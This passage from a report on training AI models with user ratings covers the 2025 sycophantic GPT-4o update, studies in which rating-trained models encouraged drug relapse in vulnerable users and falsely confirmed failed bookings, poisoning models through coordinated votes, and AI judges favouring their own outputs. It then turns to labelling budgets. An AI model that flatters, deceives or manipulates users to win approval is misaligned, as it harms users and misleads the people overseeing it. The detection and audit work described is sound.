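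It is also harder to tell which step caused the result. If the agent makes 400 tool calls and the discount turns out wrong, the cause may be a single decision in the first ten minutes, but one reward for the whole job applies to all 400 calls. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a short written hint at the point where the model went wrong, such as a list of the available tools just before it called one that didn't exist. The model then learned from the hint by self-distillation. Kleine Buening and colleagues' models learned from users' replies in the same way, but Cursor supplies the correction instead of waiting for a user to write one.

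Such long stretches of work were still unusual in Baumann's data, but developers are training models for them. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand exceeded 55 minutes. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a model built with SpaceX's AI unit for long-running work and trained on model-generated examples and simulated tasks. For its successor, Grok 4.7, Cursor gave more weight to problems that take many hours. Neither announcement mentions live user feedback, though Cursor may still be using it.

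Users may also check long pieces of work less carefully. When agents wrote at least 99% of the saved code, 65% of their output survived, compared with 56% when people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher survival rate may reflect less scrutiny rather than better code. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in the almost fully agent-written work, compared with 0.15 in the shared work and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a model rewarded for lasting edits would also be rewarded for every vulnerability that went unnoticed. If a customer discovers three months later that anyone can read the bicycle firm's booking records, the model will already have trained on that code. To find the flaw sooner, the AI company would have to run its own scanner or pay somebody to read the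 code the user hadn't read.

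## How training on users' approval goes wrong, and how to detect it

Programmers sometimes keep AI-written code without noticing a flaw in it, and chatbot users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer that misleads or harms them. Training a model on that approval makes such outputs more likely. Such training probably contributed to the failure of a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

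### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI trained it with several rewards for answers that were correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

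The new model generally did well in offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users were more likely to come back daily.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some said this one felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had found the model too eager to validate users, and had opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, so it had only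 the testers' impressions to weigh against good A/B results, and that it released the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The updated ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

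OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller and more cautious account later that week, it said that several changes may have combined to weaken the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the problem solely to putting too much weight on conversations that users had liked. OpenAI's fuller account doesn't identify a single cause, and it gives neither the reward weights nor the results of leaving out one change at a time.

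Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores an honest answer about the cereal café 0.2 points above a flattering one. Adding a ratings reward that scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher, at a weight of 0.3, cuts the honest answer's lead by 0.12 points to 0.08. Another change, perhaps to the training data, would on its own halve the original lead to 0.1. With both changes, the flattering answer scores 0.02 points higher, which no test of either change alone would have predicted.

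OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The rollback solved only part of the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that the company had just restored. The commercial pressure also remained, and in October the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo with the goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

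### Models that single out vulnerable users

The April update changed ChatGPT's behaviour so widely that people complained right away. A model that misbehaved with only a few people would be much harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training on ratings can produce such a model. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and let it talk to users simulated by other language models. They then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the process with the updated model.

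| Task | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
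| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

All the simulated users in these experiments could be manipulated into approving harmful answers, so the results are unsurprising. The researchers also admit that the advice task was unrealistic. In their more important experiment, which used the therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement to do harm, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It distinguished the two groups using background information about each user, even when that information didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

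Training favours a model that gives each group the advice it rewards, because that model gets the best score from both. Suppose approval scores 1 and disapproval −1, and 98% of users approve of sound advice while the other 2% approve of harmful advice. Giving everybody sound advice scores an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everybody harmful advice scores −0.96. Giving each group what it rewards scores 1. That is only 0.04 higher than sound advice for everybody, an increase a company would either overlook or count as a small success.

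Annotators are less exposed to this, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer. It can't tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses, as it can with a user who has described their life to it. Replacing annotators' ratings with users' ratings therefore saves money but adds a risk. Models can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues cite a study led by Jiaxin Wen in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

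The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

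Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the tests showed no difference at all. Reading the model's written reasoning wouldn't have been a reliable check either, since the model almost always justified harmful advice there as good for the user. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour after training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights, so the problem wasn't limited to one small model.

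Later research on real users supports the idea that harmful conversations can earn approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. The risk of distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, but it was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three received a thumbs-up more often than average.

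In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, mostly to partners, former partners or relatives, and many later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave higher scores to answers that carried more of these risks, so adding such a model to the training wouldn't reliably prevent the problem.

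The study confirms that the incentive exists outside simulations. It doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour, or that Claude singled out vulnerable people. The researchers also acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to others, not just momentary pleasure. How often a deployed model learns to target a minority of users is still unknown.

### Users who corrupt feedback on purpose

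The best-known early case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and described as a machine learning project. Users soon had it posting racist and sexist messages and denying the Holocaust, as Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune. Some of this was repetition rather than learning, because Tay was partly built to repeat what people said to it. Microsoft could stop the repetition by removing that feature, but a falsehood trained into a model's weights is harder to remove, and it can reach people who have never had contact with the person responsible.

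Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one user could do this using only prompts and votes. Their simulated attacker, who could not write training examples directly, got the model to state a falsehood some of the time and voted for it whenever it appeared. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback, trained a model with 7 billion weights on the mixture, then asked it questions as a different user would.

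When 200 of 2,000 training examples were corrupt, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal on as many as 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, 100 corrupt examples raised the rate from 34% to 73%, even when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of corrupt votes mattered more than their share of the total, so a company can't assume that millions of honest ratings will offset them. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a standard benchmark wouldn't have revealed the attack.

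The attack worked less well when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 examples were corrupt, the model repeated the falsehood in only 16% of answers. In coding, however, 200 corrupt examples were enough to make the model write a known security weakness into 60% of its solutions. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to overturn what it has learned.

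These were small open models, and commercial services may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. A service could sensibly cap how many ratings from one account enter a training run, or ignore an unusual claim until several unconnected accounts have approved it. Neither safeguard would stop somebody who controls many accounts.

### When a model improves on the job, and when it decays

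Honest users can also teach a model to fail, simply by being polite. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this in a model with 0.6 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted. Each night it trained on the attempts that some judge had accepted as good. Kongsilp tested it on 50 other shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100, and compared several judges over 14 days:

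| Who decided which attempts were good | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's record of the true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words in view | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

Models that judged themselves averaged 45 to 55 after a week but then lost most of the gain, and they never recovered in runs lasting a year. Kongsilp therefore trained a separate model to read users' reactions and kept it fixed, so that the learning model couldn't influence how it was judged.

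An early version of this reader failed once the simulated users behaved more like real people. After the model bought nothing, one user wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this its highest score. Three of five runs collapsed after training on one to three such failures on the first night, and for most purposes the model stopped buying anything.

A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result and, if so, whether it was good. Four of five runs with this version scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached by training on true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model learned from about two attempts a day instead of about 20. By day 60, those four runs had fallen to 9–22, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why the scores fell.

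Early mistakes were especially damaging. Of 20 runs that used one of the readers, seven trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 points or below. Each run had at most six lessons that night, so a single bad one had a large influence. A company that trains on millions of ratings at a time is less vulnerable to one mistake, but a larger sample doesn't help if users habitually thank the model when it fails.

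The reader couldn't help at all when users didn't know the outcome. In a simulated customer service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed a booking or an order. The reader correctly recognised their thanks as sincere, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by a model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23% to 4%. Misplaced thanks don't explain all of that decline, since training only on true successes also lowered the rate, to 13%, possibly because most of those successes came from one kind of task.

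The models were tiny and the users were simulated, so the figures don't predict what would happen to ChatGPT. But this failure resembles the one in Williams's booking task, where users also approved of work they couldn't check. Interpreting what users say more accurately wouldn't solve this, because users can't report facts they don't have.

### Who leaves feedback, and what they can know

Even accurate ratings can mislead if the users who leave them are unrepresentative. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose quality was 34% according to user ratings, while the corrected estimate was 83%. Users are most likely to rate an answer when it delights them or, more often, when something has gone wrong.

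If *q* is the share of answers that are good, and *g* and *b* are the chances that a user rates a good answer and a bad one, then

share of ratings that are positive = *qg* / (*qg* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

With *q* at 83%, this share falls to 34% if users are about 9.5 times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. The formula assumes that everyone who leaves a rating judges correctly.

A company can't calculate *q* from its ratings alone. Suppose 1,000 answers draw 10 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. This could happen if 90% of the answers were good and users rated about 1.1% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It could also happen if half the answers were good and users rated 2% of the good ones and 4% of the bad ones.

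Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic, weight each topic by its share of all traffic, and add rough assumptions about how readily users rate good and bad answers. On simulated feedback, their estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the plain average and 22 to 33 for the same kind of model without those assumptions. They argue that a company can base the assumptions on its own feedback records, but the counts in the example would fit more than one assumption. Having people judge a random sample of answers would be safer.

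Comparisons between two versions of a model suffer less from this, because the same kinds of users rate both. They can still be misleading if an update changes which users leave ratings. A warmer model might get more thumbs-up from people who previously didn't rate answers, even if its answers are no better.

The timing of feedback also limits what it can measure. Users of Meta's chatbots tended to react late in a conversation or as they said goodbye, which is how one model learned to say goodbye at the wrong times. At that point, a user who asked for advice knows whether it was pleasant to read but not whether it will work. Someone who sends a former partner a message the chatbot drafted may be satisfied at first and regret it hours later. Correcting for who leaves ratings would give a better estimate of users' initial satisfaction, but it wouldn't show whether they later regretted taking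 the advice.

### Checks before and after release

**Held-out human ratings** come from people who judge a random sample of all answers, including those that users didn't rate. The company keeps these ratings out of training so that the model can't learn to please the judges. With a sample of 400 answers, the estimate would usually be within four points of a true quality of 83%, so this check would have exposed the misleading 34% in Morandi and Viswanathan's example. It would probably also have caught version 12 of Meta's character model, which scored well on its reward model but made people less active.

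Annotators need to see more than the user did. Without the booking record, an annotator would approve of a false confirmation just as the customer did. A random sample is also likely to miss rare harm. If one conversation in a thousand is seriously harmful, a sample of 400 will contain 0.4 such cases on average, so the company should sample more heavily from conversations about personal subjects such as health and relationships.

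In a **sycophancy test**, testers ask a model the same question several times, changing the user's stated opinion, and count how often the answer changes to match. Such a test would probably have caught the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It would have missed the models that targeted 2% of users. To find those, testers would have to keep the request the same and vary the user's character and history, using conversations like the ones in training.

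Testers can also measure the effect on people directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed as a result. Such experiments could detect manipulation that an AI judge overlooks, but they need many human participants for each model.

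**Limits on reward gain** stop training when a score rises suspiciously far. Meta's 65% ceiling on reward-model win rates would have flagged version 12. A better rule would compare the users' reward with independent human ratings at several points in training, and keep the last version for which both had risen. This comparison would have raised doubts about Meta's heart-trained models, whose helpfulness scores fell as their hearts increased. It would have done little against targeting, which raised the average reward by only 0.04 in the worked example.

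**Delayed outcomes** show whether an answer turned out well. A company could check a day later that a booking exists, count returned purchases, or ask people after a month whether they regret following some advice. These checks would have caught the false bookings and the failures that customers gave thanks for, and found some of the users who regretted sending Claude's messages. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the users who had adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement still held it, so the checks would have missed them.

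These results arrive slowly. Cursor can replace its coding model every five hours, long before anyone knows whether last month's code has caused problems, so delayed outcomes can only guide later versions. Until those outcomes are known, developers need faster measures, such as the number of completed edits, which revealed one of Composer's reward hacks.

**Staged release** gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. It could have caught Tay's failure if the early users had included people trying to provoke the chatbot. It wouldn't have been enough for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group, who liked it. The company would also have had to ask about flattery, read written complaints and let its testers' doubts delay the next stage. Still, a slower release would have limited the harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so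 a first stage of 1% would have exposed about five million people to the update.

Between stages, engineers can give the old and new versions the same factual questions and coding tasks and inspect any answers that differ. This could reveal a corrupted fact or a tendency to write insecure code, but only if the questions cover it. The comparison should include an older version that has passed all the other checks, as well as the current one. OpenAI's March version, for example, was already too sycophantic but looked balanced beside the April update.

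## Deciding which paid judgements user data can replace

Even a company that collects many ratings and corrections from its users has to decide how many judgements to buy for its next model, which depends on what it needs annotators to do. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child with a fever. An annotator could write an example answer, choose the better of two answers, judge whether an answer is safe, check the dose, or grade the answer in a final test of the model. The parent's reactions can replace some of this work.

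### What users can and can't judge

User data replace written examples best when people edit the model's output inside the product. Tencent's Echo could learn from the lines programmers rewrote because the editor recorded them. The parent won't rewrite the chatbot's answer, because she doesn't know the right one. She still supplies a real question, which an annotator would otherwise have to invent, and perhaps a follow-up such as "He weighs 14 kilos, does that matter?" A model can use the follow-up to write a better first answer. But a new product has no users, so somebody has to write its first examples, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT.

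Users' choices can replace many paid preference judgements about length, tone or what the person meant. If the parent prefers an answer that gives the dose in the first line, her choice is better evidence than an annotator's guess about what parents like. But if two answers give different doses, her choice is almost no evidence of which dose is correct, and she may well pick the more confident answer. Users also rarely see two answers to the same question, while annotators do, which is one reason Meta kept annotators as the main source of reward for its AI characters.

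User feedback is a poor substitute for paid safety judgements, because an answer the user likes may harm someone else. WildChat users tended to praise models for complying with improper requests. Logs are still useful for finding cases, since they contain real attempts to get round a refusal, but somebody then has to decide what the chatbot should have done.

Judging whether a dose is correct requires a pharmacist. Some users are experts too, and a programmer whose tests fail knows that the code is wrong. But many professionals use business accounts, which most providers exclude from training by default. User data can also help a company decide which questions to pay experts to judge, for instance by showing that thousands of parents ask about doses and hardly anyone asks about rare drugs.

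For the final evaluation, users supply the questions and A/B tests record how users behave, but the answers nobody rated still have no grade. If the company also grades the new model by the same user reactions it trained on, a model that has learned to exploit those reactions will pass the evaluation.

### How much AI feedback saves

AI feedback saves annotators' work without any user data, so its savings should be counted separately. Anthropic used it early on for safety judgements, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote a short list of principles and had a model criticise and revise its own answers to provocative prompts. They fine-tuned the model on the revisions, then had a model choose between pairs of answers according to the principles. About 183,000 of these choices replaced annotators' judgements about harm. The reward model still learned helpfulness from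 about 135,000 comparisons judged by people.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI and human feedback in *RLAIF* (2023). They trained one model on a language model's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and another on people's choices. Human judges preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. The judges split evenly between the two trained models. This was a favourable case for AI feedback, because judging a summary of a short post takes no special knowledge.

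A more recent comparison suggests that AI feedback can match ordinary human labels but not carefully cleaned ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on different sets of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model with the same model before it had learned from any preferences:

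| Source of labels | Wins, chatbot answers | Wins, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People only, original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People only, cleaned labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people, on hard cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |

With 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so GPT-4o's labels did about as well as the original human ones, with a small fraction of the work. The original labels were a low standard, though. To clean them, the researchers trained a reward model on all of them, then reversed the 25% of chatbot labels and 20% of summary labels that conflicted with its predictions.

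*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' labels often express no real preference, especially on complex questions about values, and suggests checking whether each person's attitude is consistent. If an annotator chooses one answer on Monday and the other on Thursday, a model can match those labels without learning anything about what people want.

AI judges can also favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models scored their own outputs above others' even when human annotators considered them equally good. This bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. A company that let such a model choose between its own answer and a pharmacist's could train the next version away from the better answer. Xu's team used a Claude model as its judge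 partly to avoid this kind of bias, because GPT models had supplied the labels.

A company can reduce such errors by having people label some of the same material. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes a method that corrects for the AI judge's bias, and reports that it works better than mixing human and AI labels. The company still needs some human labels to know how large the bias is.

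### Sending hard cases to people

The last row of the table comes from a system called RLTHF, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. It tries to find the labels that GPT-4o got wrong, so that people can spend their time on those:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these choices, then scores both answers. For each pair, the system calculates Δ, the score of the answer GPT-4o chose minus the score of the other one.
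3. The system sorts the pairs by Δ. A high value means that the choice fits a pattern the reward model found across the data, so GPT-4o was probably right. A value near or below zero suggests a hard case or a mistake.
4. The system reverses the labels with the most negative values without asking anyone. People judge the pairs just above those.
5. A new reward model trains on the people's labels, each repeated four times, and on GPT-4o's more reliable ones. The cycle then starts again.

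The system uses the shape of the sorted scores to estimate where the reliable region begins. If that region begins at a Δ of 2, the system reverses labels below −2, and people start with the pairs just above −2. To reduce the number of human labels further, the researchers ran these cycles on a random quarter of the data and used the final reward model to label the rest.

On the chatbot answers, RLTHF raised accuracy on held-out pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, using about 9,700 human labels instead of 161,000. On the summaries, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%, using about 6,500 labels instead of 93,000. The gain per human label was about 16 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs for the chatbot answers, and about five times as large for the summaries. In a test that began with the weaker GPT-4o mini, five cycles without human labels raised accuracy on the chatbot answers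 only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while five cycles with them raised it to 87.7%.

However, no annotators took part in the experiment. When the system needed a human judgement, it looked up an existing label from the cleaned set. The researchers needed all the original labels to produce that set, and they had removed many of the disagreements typical of hard cases. Real annotators often disagree, so new ones would probably give RLTHF less consistent answers, especially on the pairs it chose for them. The researchers argue that people with fewer pairs to judge would make fewer mistakes. That is plausible, but the 6–7% figure is better evidence of the potential savings from targeting than of a company's actual savings.

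RLTHF used no user data, so none of this saving comes from users. A company with user logs could combine the two approaches by sending annotators the answers that users complained about or asked for again.

### Choosing the next comparison

Active selection takes targeting further by choosing each new comparison based on how much the reward model is likely to learn from it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that some pairs are more important than others. If a reward model gives one answer a 95% chance of winning, the expected information from asking a person is about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if the chance is 50%.

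Paying people to label the most uncertain pairs can still waste money, because people may have no common preference between the two responses. One common method, described in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), is to train several reward models and ask people about the pairs on which the models disagree most. If five models all predict a 50% chance that people will prefer the first response, the pair may be a toss-up that more labels won't settle. If they predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, they have learned different rules, and a person's answer would help show which is right.

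Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, chose which responses to compare by adapting the pairing system of Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. Their method also considers how much each comparison is likely to reveal. With few labels, it clearly beat the other methods they tried, including random pairing. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a system that estimates the quality of each response, updates the estimates as labels arrive, and uses them to pick the next pair. Its designers expect human labels to be particularly expensive in specialist fields and in languages with little data.

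These methods don't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a method that looked for prompts on which the model was uncertain, then filtered pairs of answers by the difference in their reward scores. It struggled to beat random choice with the same number of labels. The paper notes that answers from a strong current model already form a rich and relevant set, so selection can add less. Active selection therefore seems most worth trying when each label is expensive and the budget is small, as with a pharmacist's checks. A large company buying cheap comparisons may do nearly as well by choosing at random.

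### How Google Search combines clicks and ratings

Google Search has had far more user data than any chatbot for most of its history, but Google still pays people to judge its results and combines their judgements with that data. Pandu Nayak, a vice-president of search, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that the company had about 16,000 raters around the world (The Capitol Forum, 2023). They study a 160-page guide, take a test, then judge how well results match a sample of queries. Google turns their judgements into an information satisfaction score, or IS score, from 0 to 100. Removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point.

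A lawyer asked Google engineer Pandu Nayak why Google used raters when it had live traffic. He answered that clicks can be extremely misleading, because people click on sensational headlines that lead to poor pages. When Google slightly improves the quality of the pages it shows, the results of its live experiments tend to look worse. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) adds that clicks are easy to manipulate and depend on a link's position. If someone searches for "currency conversion", the first result may get the most clicks just because it is first. A system that relied on those clicks would keep it there even if the second result was better.

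Google's main ranking models therefore learn from both sources. Oard (2023), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, lists what each component uses. Together with Nayak's account, the list shows roughly how the process works:

1. Google trains a model such as RankBrain or DeepRank on search logs, which record what people searched for and clicked on.
2. It then fine-tunes the model on raters' scores.
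3. The model's output becomes one of several hundred signals that help to decide the ranking. Others measure things such as the trustworthiness of a page.
4. Before a change goes live, raters judge the new results, and live experiments show how users respond.

Even Navboost, essentially a large table of what people clicked on for each query, has settings that Google chooses to maximise raters' scores. For most other signals, engineers fit a formula to data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025).

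Google has kept its raters while reducing its use of click data, so a shortage of clicks can't explain why it keeps them. In 2017 it cut the data behind Navboost by about a third after finding that this would cause no meaningful loss of quality. RankEmbed, a later model that learns from both clicks and raters' scores, used a hundredth of the data behind earlier ranking models and gave better results, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). In the same opinion, the court ordered Google to share RankEmbed's click data with qualified competitors but not the raters' scores, so competitors would have to collect their own scores.

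Raters can also misjudge results. Internal Google documents quoted by Oard warn that raters may not understand technical queries, can't accurately judge popularity, and often undervalue recent results. In one example, people who search for "nice pictures" normally want attractive images, but after the attack in the French city of Nice, most wanted news and pictures from there. Google's Instant Glue system can detect such a change from users' behaviour after about ten minutes, much faster than anyone could brief and pay raters.

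The two sides in the case disagreed about how much user data helps. Google's expert, Edward Fox, reported an experiment in which Google retrained six ranking components with less user data. The IS score differed by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117, while the gap between Google and Microsoft's Bing was 3.924 points. Oard objected that the experiment left out many components, including spelling correction and image results, and that a frozen copy of Google couldn't benefit from fresh clicks. He also argued that the gap with Bing was exaggerated, because Google trains on IS scores and Bing doesn't.

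Oard's objections also apply to chatbots. Fox measured the value of clicks by raters' scores, which miss some of what clicks reveal. A chatbot company that judged user data only by annotators' preferences would make the same mistake. It would also be a mistake to judge annotators only by users' behaviour.

Search also illustrates the limits of user signals for safety. Google shows helplines to people whose searches suggest that they are suicidal. It trained the model that recognises these searches on a small set of example queries, with no click data.

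### A labelling budget for one model

The invented budget below shows how these savings might combine for one model. The columns give the number of paid judgements or written examples. "AI methods" means using AI feedback and sending hard cases to people.

| Paid work | Minutes each | Neither | User data only | AI methods only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 15 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
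| Preference pairs | 2 (hard cases 4) | 90,000 | 45,000 | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| Safety judgements | 2 (hard cases 3) | 30,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expert checks | 20 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Checks on user signals | 2 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Final audit | 5 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| **Total items** | | 138,400 | 95,400 | 41,400 | 36,400 |
| **Total hours** | | 8,700 | 6,400 | 5,150 | 4,250 |

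User data save 2,300 hours if the company uses nothing else, but only 900 if it already uses AI methods. The saving is smaller because both replace the same easy preference pairs, and user data also create some checking work, as they did for BlenderBot 3x. A company that adopted both at once and credited its users with the whole saving of 4,450 hours would greatly overstate their contribution. To measure it, the company would have to train the model with and without user data and keep everything else the same.

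Using both methods cuts the number of items by 74% but the hours by only 51%, because the remaining items take longer. Expert checks rise from 23% of the hours to 47%. User data might help experts choose what to check, and AI feedback might replace some expert checks in fields where models are reliable. The budget doesn't include either possibility, because a parent can't confirm that a dose is correct, and a model that favours its own output shouldn't be used to compare that output with a professional's.

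### Why the audit stays the same size

The final audit is the same size in every column because it estimates how often the finished model's answers are good. The number of judgements it needs is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

where *p* is the true share of good answers, *e* is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The company doesn't know *p* in advance, so it should plan for the worst case, which is 50%. For a margin of two percentage points,

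*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 2,401

The number of conversations in the logs doesn't appear in the formula. The company needs 2,401 judgements if it has a billion conversations, and a standard correction for small populations lowers this to 2,345 if it has only 100,000. A developer with few users therefore has to pay for almost as large an audit as OpenAI would.

The judgements have to be independent, and the company must choose the answers at random. If ten annotators judge the same 240 answers, the company gets 2,400 judgements but learns far less about the model than it would from judgements of 2,400 separate answers. The pairs that RLTHF sends to people can't serve as an audit, because RLTHF picks them for their difficulty. A random sample of the logs covers only the conversations that the company is allowed to read, so it can miss problems that mainly affect business customers.

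Many practical questions need a larger audit. If a company audits two versions of a model separately, with 2,401 judgements each, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 2.8 points. A margin of two points in each of ten languages requires about 24,000 judgements in total. These margins don't account for annotators' mistakes. If annotators can't tell whether a dose is correct, a larger sample narrows the margin without correcting their errors.

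Human evaluation can quickly become too expensive. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) calculated that checking all its main results by hand would take about 20,000 judgements, covering five models, four training methods and two baselines with 500 pairs each. The researchers used an AI judge instead and had people check a small part of the work. In all six comparisons that people checked, they agreed with the AI judge on which side did better. This supports the overall conclusions, but it doesn't show that the AI judge measured the size of each difference correctly.

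An AI judge can reduce the human grading an audit needs if people measure the judge's errors. Suppose the judge approves 88% of a very large sample of answers. On a random subset that people also grade, the judge approves 87% and people approve 80%. The company can subtract this seven-point difference from 88% and estimate the true share at 81%. The human grades are then needed only to estimate the difference. If the judge and people disagree on 10% of answers, with errors equally common in both directions, about 960 human judgements give the same two-point margin. If they disagree on 25%, about as often as GPT-4o differed from the cleaned labels for chatbot answers, this simple correction again needs about 2,400 human judgements, so it doesn't reduce the number.

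## What has happened to the market for paid human input

The paid hours behind one model fell by half in the invented budget, but the actual market has grown. AI companies were spending far more on human input in late 2026 than in 2022, and more of the money was going to lawyers, accountants and other professionals. User data may still have saved a great deal of labour, because a company can buy less human input for each model while buying more in total.

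### Revenue

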